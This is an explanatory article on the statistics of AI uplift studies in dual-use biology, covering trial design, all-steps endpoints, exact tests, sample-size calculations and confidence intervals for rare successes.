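# Statistical power and endpoint design in AI uplift studies with rare successes

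## What an uplift study measures and how its result is tested

An AI uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with AI assistance than without it. Researchers have run such studies in fields such as software development, legal work and customer service. The studies most important for AI safety involve dangerous or dual-use tasks, often in biology. Dual-use tasks require skills that are useful for both ordinary research and making weapons. The AI is nearly always a large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

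Most beginners fail at a hard laboratory task, whatever help they have. If only a handful of people succeed in each group of an uplift study, the researchers may be unable to tell whether the AI did nothing or doubled the success rate. Their ability to tell depends heavily on how they define success and how many people they recruit.

Uplift can be zero or negative, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. Organisations also use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these experiments, notes that OpenAI rarely uses it and, when it does, means the improvement of one model version over another, without comparing human performance.

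### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems that a model works through alone. Developers could once use benchmarks to reassure themselves easily, because a model that scored well below experts on biology questions probably could not help a beginner do the experts' work. By early 2025 this reasoning no longer applied, because OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

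A high score is much less conclusive than a low one, because the beginner still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the advice by hand with unfamiliar equipment. As METR puts it, an uplift study measures the combined effect of what the model can do and what its users get out of it, so a disappointing result does not by itself show which of the two fell short. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the beginners' clumsiness at the bench was not the full explanation.

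Developers and governments want this evidence to help decide whether to release models and with what safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety tests, that tests for dangerous capabilities are a key part of AI companies' own safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House and of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Uplift studies are one such test. Anthropic described a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning bioweapons in its report on the Claude 4 models. The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory funded a laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), with model access from OpenAI.

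### The basic design

Nearly all uplift studies are randomised controlled trials. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, and 15 of those were randomised trials with at least two groups, or "arms". The median study had 110 participants, the smallest had fewer than 20, and the largest had nearly 5,000.

Researchers first recruit participants. They can't recruit actual attackers, so they look for stand-ins, such as students or professionals, whose skills resemble those of the people they worry about. If the worry is about novices, they screen out anyone with much laboratory experience. Before the next step, they should also record how well each participant knows the subject and how used they are to AI tools, since both could affect the result.

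Next, a random draw places each participant in one of the arms. This is the step that lets the study speak about causes. If people could choose, the keener or more technically able ones might all pick the AI, and their success would look like the AI's doing. A random draw spreads skill, patience and motivation across the arms evenly on average, which leaves two explanations for a difference in results: the AI, or luck. (The statistics below deal with luck.)

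The AI arm gets AI assistance plus the internet, while the internet-only arm gets the internet alone. Both arms need internet access because the policy question is what AI adds to what anyone can already look up. If the comparison group had no tools at all, the measured uplift would include everything a search engine would have given them. Other studies use other comparisons, including access to human experts, and an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows which comparison the study used.

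Keeping the control group from using the treatment is harder in an uplift study than in a drug trial, because anyone can open a chatbot, while a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug. In the largest public laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked LLMs on the internet-only arm's laptops and on the network. Some participants may also drop out or break the rules. The usual main analysis keeps them in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, because removing people afterwards can undo the balance that random assignment created.

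The last step is scoring. Participants always know whether they have an AI to talk to, which may change how hard they try or how confident they feel. But graders can score each piece of work without learning which arm it came from. This is called blind assessment, and it prevents their expectations about AI from affecting the scores. For work that needs human judgement, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the order and checking how closely different graders agree.

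### What counts as an outcome

In some studies, participants do laboratory work and an assessor checks whether they have produced the required result. In others, participants write a plan, which experts grade for qualities such as accuracy or viability. In a third kind, participants answer test questions with known answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices this way on eight biology benchmarks.

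The choice can change the finding. In the results that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, sets side by side, the large gain is on digital tasks of the test-question sort. Two studies of threat planning and one laboratory trial found no difference that chance could not easily explain. (The studies also used different models and different people, so the outcome is probably only part of the reason.)

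A single study usually records many outcomes, so researchers may be tempted to emphasize whichever one shows an effect. If the AI has no effect and they run twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The standard remedy is to choose one outcome in advance as the study's main test, called the primary endpoint, and preferably to pre-register it in a dated public record. A surprising result among the other outcomes is then closer to a lead than to a finding.

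### Three ways to state the same effect

In a hypothetical study with 100 people in each arm, 20 people in the internet-only arm succeed, a baseline rate of 20%. In the AI arm, 30 succeed.

The *risk difference* is the success rate in the AI arm minus the rate in the internet-only arm: 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points. For every 100 people with AI access, ten more succeed. ("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the event under study was often illness or death. Here it just means the rate of success.)

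The *risk ratio* is the AI arm's success rate divided by the other arm's. Here it is 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5, so people in the AI arm were one and a half times as likely to succeed.

The *odds ratio* does the same with odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 30/70, or 0.43, in the AI arm and 20/80, or 0.25, in the internet-only arm, so their ratio is about 1.71. Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, a common statistical model for yes/no outcomes, produces them directly. It is easy to misread 1.71 as "71% more likely to succeed", when participants in the AI arm were 50% more likely to succeed.

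All three numbers describe the same 50 successes. How large the effect sounds depends on which one the reader sees, and on the baseline rate, as some variations on the example show:

| Successes out of 100, internet-only arm | Successes out of 100, AI arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 point | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 points | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| 60 | 70 | 10 points | 1.17 | 1.56 |

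AI raises the success rate by half in each of the first two rows, but in the first row that means one more person in a hundred succeeds. It adds ten percentage points in each of the last two rows, but in the last row that is only about a sixth more than the success rate without AI.

For misuse, the difference is probably more useful than the ratio if readers have some idea of how many people would try. With 1,000 attempts, the first row implies 10 extra successes and the second implies 100. The ratio helps when the baseline rate outside the study is unknown, but only if AI multiplies the chance of success by roughly the same factor everywhere, which could easily be false. A careful study gives the raw counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

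### Could it be luck?

Even if the AI made no difference, the arms would rarely have exactly the same results. A significance test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. This probability is the p-value. Researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below the significance level, a threshold they set beforehand, normally at 5%.

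Fisher's exact test is a common choice for counts like these. The invented study had 50 successes among 200 people, and the test assumes that those 50 would have succeeded in either arm. If a computer repeatedly shuffled all 200 people into two groups of 100, 30 or more of the 50 would land in the AI arm about 7% of the time. Because that is above 5%, the result is not statistically significant, even though the AI arm's success rate was 1.5 times the other arm's.

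This was a one-sided test, since it counted only gaps in the AI's favour. A two-sided test also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, which here doubles the p-value to about 14%. With 32 successes in the AI arm instead of 30, the one-sided p-value would be 3.8% and the two-sided one 7.6%, so only the one-sided result would be significant. A one-sided test is more likely to detect a real benefit, but it cannot show that AI made people perform worse, which can happen when a model gives bad advice. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's test, which is defensible when the question is whether AI helps, provided that nobody chooses the test after seeing the data.

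*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a much stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, arguing that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. With this threshold, a study of the same size will miss more real effects. That seems a questionable trade for a test of dangerous capabilities, because missing a real effect may well do more harm than a false positive.

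A study's ability to avoid such misses is called its *power*, the probability that it finds a statistically significant result if a stated true effect exists. Power depends on the size of that effect, so the same study can have high power to detect a tripling of the success rate and low power to detect a modest rise. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, a study with 100 people per arm and a one-sided Fisher's test at the 5% level would find a significant result less than half the time.

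So a non-significant result does not mean that there is no effect. A 95% *confidence interval* shows this more clearly. It is a range that researchers compute by a method which, over many repeated studies, captures the true value 95% of the time. In the invented study, a standard approximation puts the interval for the risk difference at about −2 to +22 percentage points, and the interval for the risk ratio at about 0.92 to 2.46. The data are consistent with an AI that slightly lowers the success rate and with one that more than doubles it. "No significant difference" is a correct summary of this result, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to release a model.

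### Why the whole chain matters

In the invented study, "success" could be anything, but in misuse, partial success often leaves a person with nothing usable. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra adds that the risk across the whole pathway is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

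A laboratory study is one of those snapshots, and the same reasoning applies within it. A participant who completes two of three necessary tasks has learned something but has no finished product. This is the argument for an all-steps endpoint, which counts participants as successful only if they complete every required task. Such an endpoint is much closer than a quiz score to the outcome people fear, and it guards against what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question".

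But it is only one route, and one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on a chosen pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied. The all-steps endpoint also ignores partial progress, so a participant who fails at the last task gets the same score as one who never started.

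## Why requiring every step makes successes rare

An all-steps endpoint can produce a very low success rate even when no single step is especially hard. For example, a hypothetical workflow might have three steps, which 60%, 40% and 40% of participants can complete. If success at each step is independent of success at the others, the success rate for the whole workflow is the product of the step rates, 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, or 9.6%. Out of 1,000 participants, 600 would pass the first step, 240 would pass the first two, and 96 would pass all three.

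Each extra step multiplies the overall success rate by another number below one. A fourth step with a 40% pass rate brings it down to 3.8%, and a fifth brings it to 1.5%. Success also becomes rare when there are many easy steps. If people pass each step 90% of the time, about 35% get through ten steps and 12% get through twenty.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same multiplication to estimate the chance that a cyberattack succeeds. It defines each step's rate as the chance of passing that step after passing every earlier one, so the product is exact even if the steps are related. If the rates instead cover all participants, including those who failed earlier, the product is exact only when the steps are independent. The paper also covers attacks that need only one of several routes to work. Two independent routes that each work 40% of the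 time give a 64% chance that at least one works and a 16% chance that both do.

### When the same people pass everything

Steps are rarely independent, because a careful, patient person tends to do well at all of them. Suppose half the participants are careful and patient, and they pass the first step 90% of the time and each of the other two 70% of the time. The remaining participants pass the first step 30% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Across the whole group, the step rates are still 60%, 40% and 40%. But 44% of the careful half pass all three steps and almost none of the others do, so the overall success rate is about 22%, more than double the 9.6% we get by multiplying the three step rates.

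For two steps, a formula gives the joint rate. Meyer, Mesenbrink and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an exploratory phase 2b platform trial in NASH*, list it among several ways to specify two related outcomes when simulating a liver-disease trial:

joint rate = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the step rates and r is the correlation between the two outcomes. When r is zero, the joint rate is the product of the step rates. When r is positive, people who pass one step are more likely to pass the other, and the second term raises the joint rate. For the first two steps of the example, r is 0.375, so the joint rate is 0.24 + 0.375 × 0.24 = 0.33. With three or more steps, the correlations between pairs don't fully determine the joint rate, so planners have to make a further assumption.

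Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between two of their three core tasks when they planned their trial. This assumption raised the expected all-steps rate in the internet-only arm from 13.0% to 18.8%, so it accounted for nearly a third of the planned rate.

The results also suggest that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Multiplying the task success rates in each arm predicts that two or three people would complete all three tasks, but nine did. Some of this overlap arose because participants had to succeed at one task before they could attempt another, but accounting for that raises the expected number to only about four.

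Success on different steps can also be negatively correlated. When time is short, hours spent on one step leave fewer for the others, so the rate of completing every step can fall below the product of the individual step rates.

The share of participants who pass every step can't exceed the success rate of the hardest step, however strongly success on the steps is correlated, because nobody can finish without passing that step. If three steps have success rates of 60%, 40% and 40%, at most 40% of participants can pass all three. If one step has a 5% success rate, at most 5% can finish, even if everyone passes every other step.

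The ceiling also limits how high the correlation between steps can be, as Meyer and colleagues explain. For steps with success rates of 60% and 40%, r cannot exceed about 0.67, the value at which the formula gives a joint rate of 40%. Entering 0.9 would give a joint rate of 45.6%, which is impossible because it exceeds the success rate of the 40% step.

### How uplift passes through the chain

Gains at each step multiply, just as success rates do. The table compares four possible effects of AI on the invented workflow used earlier, assuming the steps are independent.

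| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All steps | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 60% | 40% | 40% | 9.6% | n/a |
| AI helps at every step | 75% | 50% | 50% | 18.75% | 1.95 |
| AI does nothing at step 3 | 75% | 50% | 40% | 15% | 1.56 |
| AI harms step 3 | 75% | 50% | 26% | 9.75% | 1.02 |
| AI helps only at step 1 | 75% | 40% | 40% | 12% | 1.25 |

If AI raises each step's success rate by a quarter, the success rate for the whole workflow nearly doubles. But in the fourth row, bad advice at one step cancels the gains at two others, so someone who saw only the all-steps result would conclude that AI made no difference.

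A step where AI has no effect leaves the risk ratio from the other steps unchanged, but it can make the absolute gain too small to detect. If only 2% of people in each arm could pass step 3, the all-steps success rate would be 0.48% without AI and 0.75% with it. The risk ratio would still be 1.56, but AI would add fewer than three successes per 1,000 people.

Hong and colleagues found this kind of uneven help in the transcripts they analysed. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct answers about which DNA pieces and reagents to use for cloning. The AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only arm, but the two arms asked for the right materials about equally often.

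Small gains at several steps can matter even if no single gain looks alarming. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, could make four of them easier. This judgement is subjective, and the paper's argument does not depend on a particular size of gain. For example, if each of those four steps became 25% more likely to succeed, the whole chain would become about 2.4 times as likely to succeed.

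These gains are harder to measure one step at a time than the table suggests, because random assignment balances the people who start a study but not those who reach step 3. If AI helps weaker participants pass the first two steps, the AI arm will have more weak participants at the third, and its pass rate there may be lower even if AI helps with that step. Hong and colleagues list participant selection and prerequisite tasks among the reasons they cannot cleanly isolate the effect of AI on each task. Comparing the share of all starters who complete every step avoids this problem.

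### Other reasons for few successes

A study's design can reduce the number of successes further. Every trial has a deadline, and a person who would have finished a week later counts as a failure. Hong and colleagues let participants retry each task as often as they liked, but only within 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and participants could not study the tasks at home. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. A determined attacker might be just as confused at first but have years to work through it.

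When participants must complete one step before starting another, they have less time for the later step. In the same trial, everyone had to pass a pipetting test before starting the main tasks. So few passed at first that the researchers introduced an easier entry standard on the second day and let anyone still stuck after ten days move on. Participants also couldn't start virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture. Someone who unlocks a task in week seven has little time left for it, and someone who never unlocks it is still counted as failing it.

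The strictness of the pass mark for each step also affects how many participants succeed. For cloning, participants had to produce two DNA constructs that matched their reference sequences exactly, apart from some permitted differences. Someone with one perfect construct and one containing a single disallowed error was scored the same as someone who had made nothing. The milestone for that task required only one construct and allowed up to ten mutations.

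Counting dropouts as non-completers also lowers the reported success rate. Of the 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them all this way. If 16% of the original group leave and 10% of those who stay succeed, the reported success rate is 8.4%. The losses in this trial were almost equal, at 12 people in one arm and 13 in the other, so they probably lowered both rates without favouring either arm.

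### Clinical trials that require several successes

Similar arithmetic applies to drug trials, because some treatments are worth approving only if they improve several outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) distinguishes two ways to require this.

With *co-primary endpoints*, a trial succeeds only if it shows an effect on each of several outcomes. A migraine drug, for example, might have to increase both the share of patients who are free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom. The two improvements need not occur in the same patients.

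A *multi-component endpoint* combines several outcomes within each patient. In the strictest form, a patient counts as a responder only if they meet every criterion. In trials of donor islet cells for type 1 diabetes, a responder may need both a normal result on a test of long-term blood sugar and no more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. The FDA would also accept this approach for migraine, with a single count of patients free of both pain and a second symptom. An all-steps endpoint applies the same rule to study participants.

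Under co-primary endpoints, the product rule applies to the trial's power. If a trial has 80% power for each of two independent outcomes, its chance of succeeding on both is 64%. The FDA suggests aiming for about 90% on each, which gives 81% overall. According to the European medicines regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002), the chances of missing a real effect add up in the worst case. Two 20% chances could therefore become 40%. Recovering the lost power takes more patients, which may be impossible for rare diseases, as *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* notes.

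When a trial must succeed on every outcome, researchers can't pick the most favorable one, so neither regulator requires a correction for multiple tests. But the FDA does not let researchers loosen the significance threshold to recover lost power, and it advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints.

Multi-component endpoints can be more efficient if a treatment tends to move all the components in the same direction within a patient, but they can lose power if it doesn't. Still, the FDA regards the choice as mainly clinical: the endpoint should reflect what would count as a benefit to the patient. Regulators can disagree about that. For NASH, a serious form of fatty liver disease, Meyer and colleagues report that the FDA recommends showing improvement on either of two liver outcomes, while its European counterpart recommends showing both.

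When the most important outcome is too rare to test well, the FDA generally makes it a secondary endpoint and uses a more frequent outcome as the primary one. For example, some cancer trials use survival without the disease getting worse as the primary endpoint and overall survival as a secondary one. This substitution is easier to defend in medicine than in a study of misuse, because slowing a disease is valuable in itself.

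### The case for the all-steps endpoint, and its cost

Active Site, the research nonprofit behind the trial by Hong and colleagues, chose completion of all three core tasks as its main measure because failing any one of them means failing to construct a virus.

A study has to count the people who completed every step, because success rates for the separate steps don't show whether the same people passed them all. Step rates of 60%, 40% and 40% are compatible with an overall rate anywhere from zero to 40%.

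The count assumes that one person works alone. A group could give each step to whoever is best at it, and might finish a workflow that none of its members could finish individually. In other ways, the endpoint in this trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous workflow, and they did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory. An all-steps rate from such a study is therefore not a direct estimate of how often real attempts would succeed.

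The drawback of requiring every step is that very few people determine the result. Active Site acknowledges that with about 76 people in each arm and a success rate near 6%, one or two lucky participants can substantially change the result. At that rate, each arm has four or five successes, so two more would raise its success rate by nearly half.

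## How few successes limit power and widen intervals

Researchers can estimate in advance how many participants they need so that luck is unlikely to hide a real effect. The usual formula for comparing two success rates is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of people in each arm, p₁ is the baseline rate and p₂ is the success rate in the AI arm. Nobody knows the true rates before the study, so researchers enter planning values.

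The terms in square brackets measure chance variation. Each person's outcome is a yes or a no, so its variance is p(1 − p). Adding the variances for the two arms, dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the risk difference, which is roughly how far the observed difference tends to fall from the true difference.

The term z_α is the number of standard errors by which the observed difference must exceed zero to be significant. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, it is 1.645. If the true difference were that large, about half of all studies would fall short by chance, so power would be about 50%. The term z_β is the number of additional standard errors needed to raise power above 50%. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Setting the true difference equal to z_α + z_β standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

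Suppose researchers want 80% power to detect a rise from 20% to 40%. The first factor is (1.645 + 0.84)², or about 6.18. The brackets contain 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the squared difference is 0.04. The study therefore needs 6.18 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 62 people per arm. The table shows the same calculation for lower baseline rates.

| Baseline rate | People per arm to detect a doubling | Expected successes, both arms together | People per arm to detect a tripling |
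|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62 | 37 | 16 |
| 10% | 155 | 46 | 47 |
| 5% | 340 | 51 | 108 |
| 2% | 897 | 54 | 294 |
| 1% | 1,820 | 55 | 603 |

At low success rates, halving the baseline roughly doubles the number of people needed to detect the same relative increase. The required sample size is proportional to the variance divided by the squared difference between the two groups' success rates. Halving both rates roughly halves the variance but quarters the squared difference. The expected number of successes hardly changes, because twice as many people each succeed about half as often. Detecting a doubling takes around 50 successes in total, so when success is rare, researchers have to recruit hundreds or thousands of people.

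A low baseline success rate reduces power only for relative effects, such as a doubling. A gain of ten percentage points is easier to detect from a low baseline than from a higher one. Detecting a rise from 1% to 11% takes about 67 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 229. A small trial of a very hard task may therefore be able to detect an AI that turns many failures into successes, but it has little chance of detecting one that raises the success rate from 1% to 2%.

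The table slightly understates the required sample sizes because the formula approximates the scatter of results with a bell curve. If researchers plan to use Fisher's exact test, a standard correction adds about 11% to 16% to the sample sizes needed to detect a doubling.

### Exact tests and very small counts

Fisher's exact test, which treats the total number of successes as fixed, is easy to do by hand when that total is small.

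Suppose a study has 100 people in each arm, four people succeed, and all four are in the AI arm. If AI makes no difference, the first success has a 100 in 200 chance of being in the AI arm. The second then has a 99 in 199 chance, the third 98 in 198 and the fourth 97 in 197. Multiplying these gives a 6.1% chance that all four are in the AI arm. Even this split, the most lopsided possible with four successes, is not significant at the one-sided 5% level. In larger studies the probability rises towards 1/16, or 6.25%. It drops below 5% only if each arm has 15 people or fewer.

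With five successes, the result is significant if all five are in the AI arm (p = 0.030) but not if one is in the internet-only arm (p = 0.18). With eight successes, at least seven must be in the AI arm for the result to be significant. With nine, the total in the trial by Hong and colleagues, at least eight must be.

These requirements can leave a study with almost no chance of a significant result. If the true rates are 1% and 2%, a study with 100 people per arm will have four or fewer successes in total about four times in five. Then no split of the successes between the arms can be significant under Fisher's test.

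The jumps between possible p-values also make the test conservative, meaning that its real false-alarm rate is below the nominal 5%. With five successes, the only significant result is five to none, which chance produces 3% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 3%. With four successes, no result can be significant, so the rate is zero.

Barnard's test and Boschloo's test reduce this waste by not treating the total number of successes as fixed. They take every pair of counts that the two arms could have produced and rank the pairs by how strongly they favour the AI arm. They then add up the probabilities of the observed pair and every other pair ranked at least as high, assuming that both arms share the same success rate. That rate is unknown, so they repeat the calculation for every possible rate and use the largest result as the p-value.

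Boschloo's test ranks the results by Fisher's p-value. Barnard's test builds its ranking step by step, starting from the most lopsided result and each time adding the one that leaves the p-value lowest. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) states that Boschloo's test is uniformly more powerful than Fisher's. It also cites a comparison in which Barnard's test had the highest average power, but Barnard's test is slow to compute.

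The example of four successes against none shows where the extra power comes from. With 100 people per arm and no effect, the chance of at least four successes in the AI arm and none in the other is at most about 2%, whatever success rate the arms share. A test could therefore treat all such results as significant and keep its false-alarm rate well below 5%. Fisher's test can't do this because it calculates its p-value only among studies with exactly four successes in total, ignoring how often such studies occur.

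*An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (Baas, Racah and colleagues, 2025) compared the power of newer exact tests with that of Fisher's test. With 50 people per arm, true rates of 1% and 15% and a one-sided 2.5% threshold, Fisher's test had 64% power and the two best alternatives had 81%. One of the two was the paper's own test, which uses an optimisation program to choose which results count as significant. This test's advantage over Fisher's test, averaged over all possible pairs of rates, was about 3 percentage points with 50 people per arm and 1 point with 150. The gain is large mainly in small studies with rates near 0% or 100%.

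The statistician Frank Yates defended Fisher's approach. He argued that the total number of successes carries very little information about whether the treatment works, so a test should treat it as given. He also thought researchers should report p-values and worry less about whether they cross a threshold. For a study of dangerous capabilities, the extra power still seems worth having.

The *mid-p* method, a simpler compromise, adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of more extreme ones. For four successes against none, this lowers Fisher's p-value from 6.1% to 3.0%. The method does not guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5%, but Fay and Hunsberger report that the rate stayed below 5% in about 90–95% of the 3,125 situations that one group of statisticians checked.

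### Intervals for rare successes

The textbook confidence interval for a success rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate. If 2 people out of 100 succeed, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a negative success rate is impossible. If nobody succeeds, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, although 100 failures don't rule out a small chance of success. According to *%diag_test*, a paper on software for evaluating diagnostic tests, this method is unreliable when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1.

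The formula goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. When the observed rate is too low by chance, the standard error is too small as well. The formula also assumes the uncertainty is symmetric, but when the observed rate is near zero, the true rate can be much further above it than below it.

*Wilson's interval* corrects this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate, p. It includes every p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed rate. It runs from 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 successes out of 100, and from 0% to 3.7% for 0 out of 100. *Improving interval estimation of binomial proportions* recommends Wilson's interval when researchers know nothing about the rate in advance, but prefers a newer method when they know the rate is close to 0 or 1.

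*Newcombe's interval* is for the risk difference. It starts with the Wilson interval for each arm, from l₁ to u₁ in the internet-only arm and from l₂ to u₂ in the AI arm, and combines the distances from the observed rates to those limits:

lower limit = (p̂₂ − p̂₁) − √((p̂₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p̂₁)²)

upper limit = (p̂₂ − p̂₁) + √((u₂ − p̂₂)² + (p̂₁ − l₁)²)

If 2 out of 100 people succeed in the internet-only arm and 4 out of 100 in the AI arm, Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to +8.0 percentage points. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, a reanalysis of 11 trials, describes Newcombe's own comparison of 11 interval methods, in which his contained the true difference more reliably than the simple ones. But he tested mainly samples of 5 to 50 people and included no exact methods.

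*Koopman's interval* is a confidence interval for the risk ratio. For each possible ratio, the method finds the best-fitting pair of success rates with that ratio. The interval includes the ratio if the observed counts would not be surprising, at the 5% level, under those two rates. For 2 successes against 4, the observed ratio is 2 and the interval runs from 0.44 to 9.2, so the data are compatible with an AI that halves the success rate and with one that multiplies it by nine. For 20 successes against 40, the observed ratio is still 2, but the interval is only about 1.3 to 3.2.

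The width of a confidence interval for the risk ratio depends mostly on the number of successes. When success is rare, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is approximately √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two arms. This formula doesn't include the number of participants, so a larger study narrows the interval only by producing more successes.

Hong and colleagues used Wilson's interval for each arm, Koopman's interval for the risk ratio, and Fisher's test. This combination is reasonable, but the interval and the p-value can lead to different conclusions. With four successes in one arm of 100 and none in the other, Koopman's 95% interval excludes a ratio of 1, which looks like evidence of an effect, but Fisher's one-sided p-value is 6.1%. Fay and Hunsberger discuss *melded intervals*, which are always consistent with Fisher's test. Researchers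 who report a mixture of methods should state in advance which one they will use to judge the result.

### When nobody succeeds

The *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit for the success rate when a study has no successes. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance equals 5%, since higher rates are hard to reconcile with the result. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n unless the sample is small.

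So if 100 people try and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. Among 1,000 similar people, that would mean 30 successes. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, about 300 people would have to try and fail. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval is nearer 3.7/n.)

If neither arm has any successes, the risk ratio could be anything. Fay and Hunsberger point out that such a result is likely whether the true ratio is 100 or 1/100, as long as both rates are very low. It does limit the risk difference, because neither rate can be much above 3/n. A trial with 100 failures in each arm is therefore good evidence against a gain of ten percentage points, but it doesn't rule out a tenfold increase from 0.1% to 1%.

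### Ruling out an effect

A study with 100 people per arm and a baseline success rate of 5% will miss a doubling of that rate more than 60% of the time, so a null result is weak evidence that there is no effect.

A claim that a model is safe requires evidence that any uplift is smaller than some amount that would matter, so the upper end of the confidence interval is the relevant figure. In the example with 2 and 4 successes, the upper end is 8 percentage points, or a ratio of 9.2. The study therefore provides some evidence against a gain of 10 points, but it does not rule out a tripling of the success rate.

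A *non-inferiority test* makes this reasoning formal. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a chosen margin. They assume that the new treatment is worse by at least that margin, and need a significant result to reject the assumption. For uplift, researchers would assume that AI raises the success rate by at least, say, five percentage points. A significant result would mean that the true gain is probably smaller. An *equivalence test* sets a margin on both sides, so it can also rule out a large drop in the success rate, but for misuse only the upper margin matters much.

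The choice of starting assumption affects who benefits from a weak study. If "no significant difference" were enough to call a model safe, a developer could get that result most easily by recruiting few people and giving them a nearly impossible task. If the developer instead had to rule out a gain of a stated size, a small study would usually fail.

The earlier formula also gives the sample size needed to rule out a gain as large as a chosen margin, if we replace its denominator with the squared gap between the margin and the true gain. With a 5% baseline, a five-point margin and an AI that has no effect, 80% power requires about 235 people per arm. If the AI truly adds two points, the gap shrinks to three points and the requirement rises to about 770 per arm. The required number grows without limit as the margin approaches the true gain, so no study can rule out every possible gain.

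Researchers also have to choose the margin, and they can't derive it from statistics. Five extra successes per 100 attempts might be tolerable for one kind of harm and disastrous for another. Researchers must also decide whether to express the margin as a difference or a ratio. At a baseline of 1%, a trial might rule out a five-percentage-point gain fairly easily, but AI could still make success almost six times as likely.

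Anything that makes the two arms more alike makes it easier to rule out a difference, a weakness shared by non-inferiority trials in medicine. If the internet-only arm secretly used chatbots, or if a faulty instrument made everyone fail, the upper limit could be low even if the AI does provide uplift. A tight interval is evidence of safety only if the study would have shown an effect if one existed.

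### Exaggerated and wrong-signed estimates

Low power also distorts the significant results that a small study finds. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two errors in such results. A *Type S error* is an estimate with the wrong sign, such as an apparent benefit from something that does harm. A *Type M error* is an estimate with the wrong magnitude. The paper measures it with the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

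Significant estimates exaggerate the effect when the true effect is too small to be significant in a given study, because only estimates inflated by chance can reach the threshold. Gelman and Carlin calculate that at 80% power, significant estimates are on average 1.12 times the true effect and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration starts to be a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

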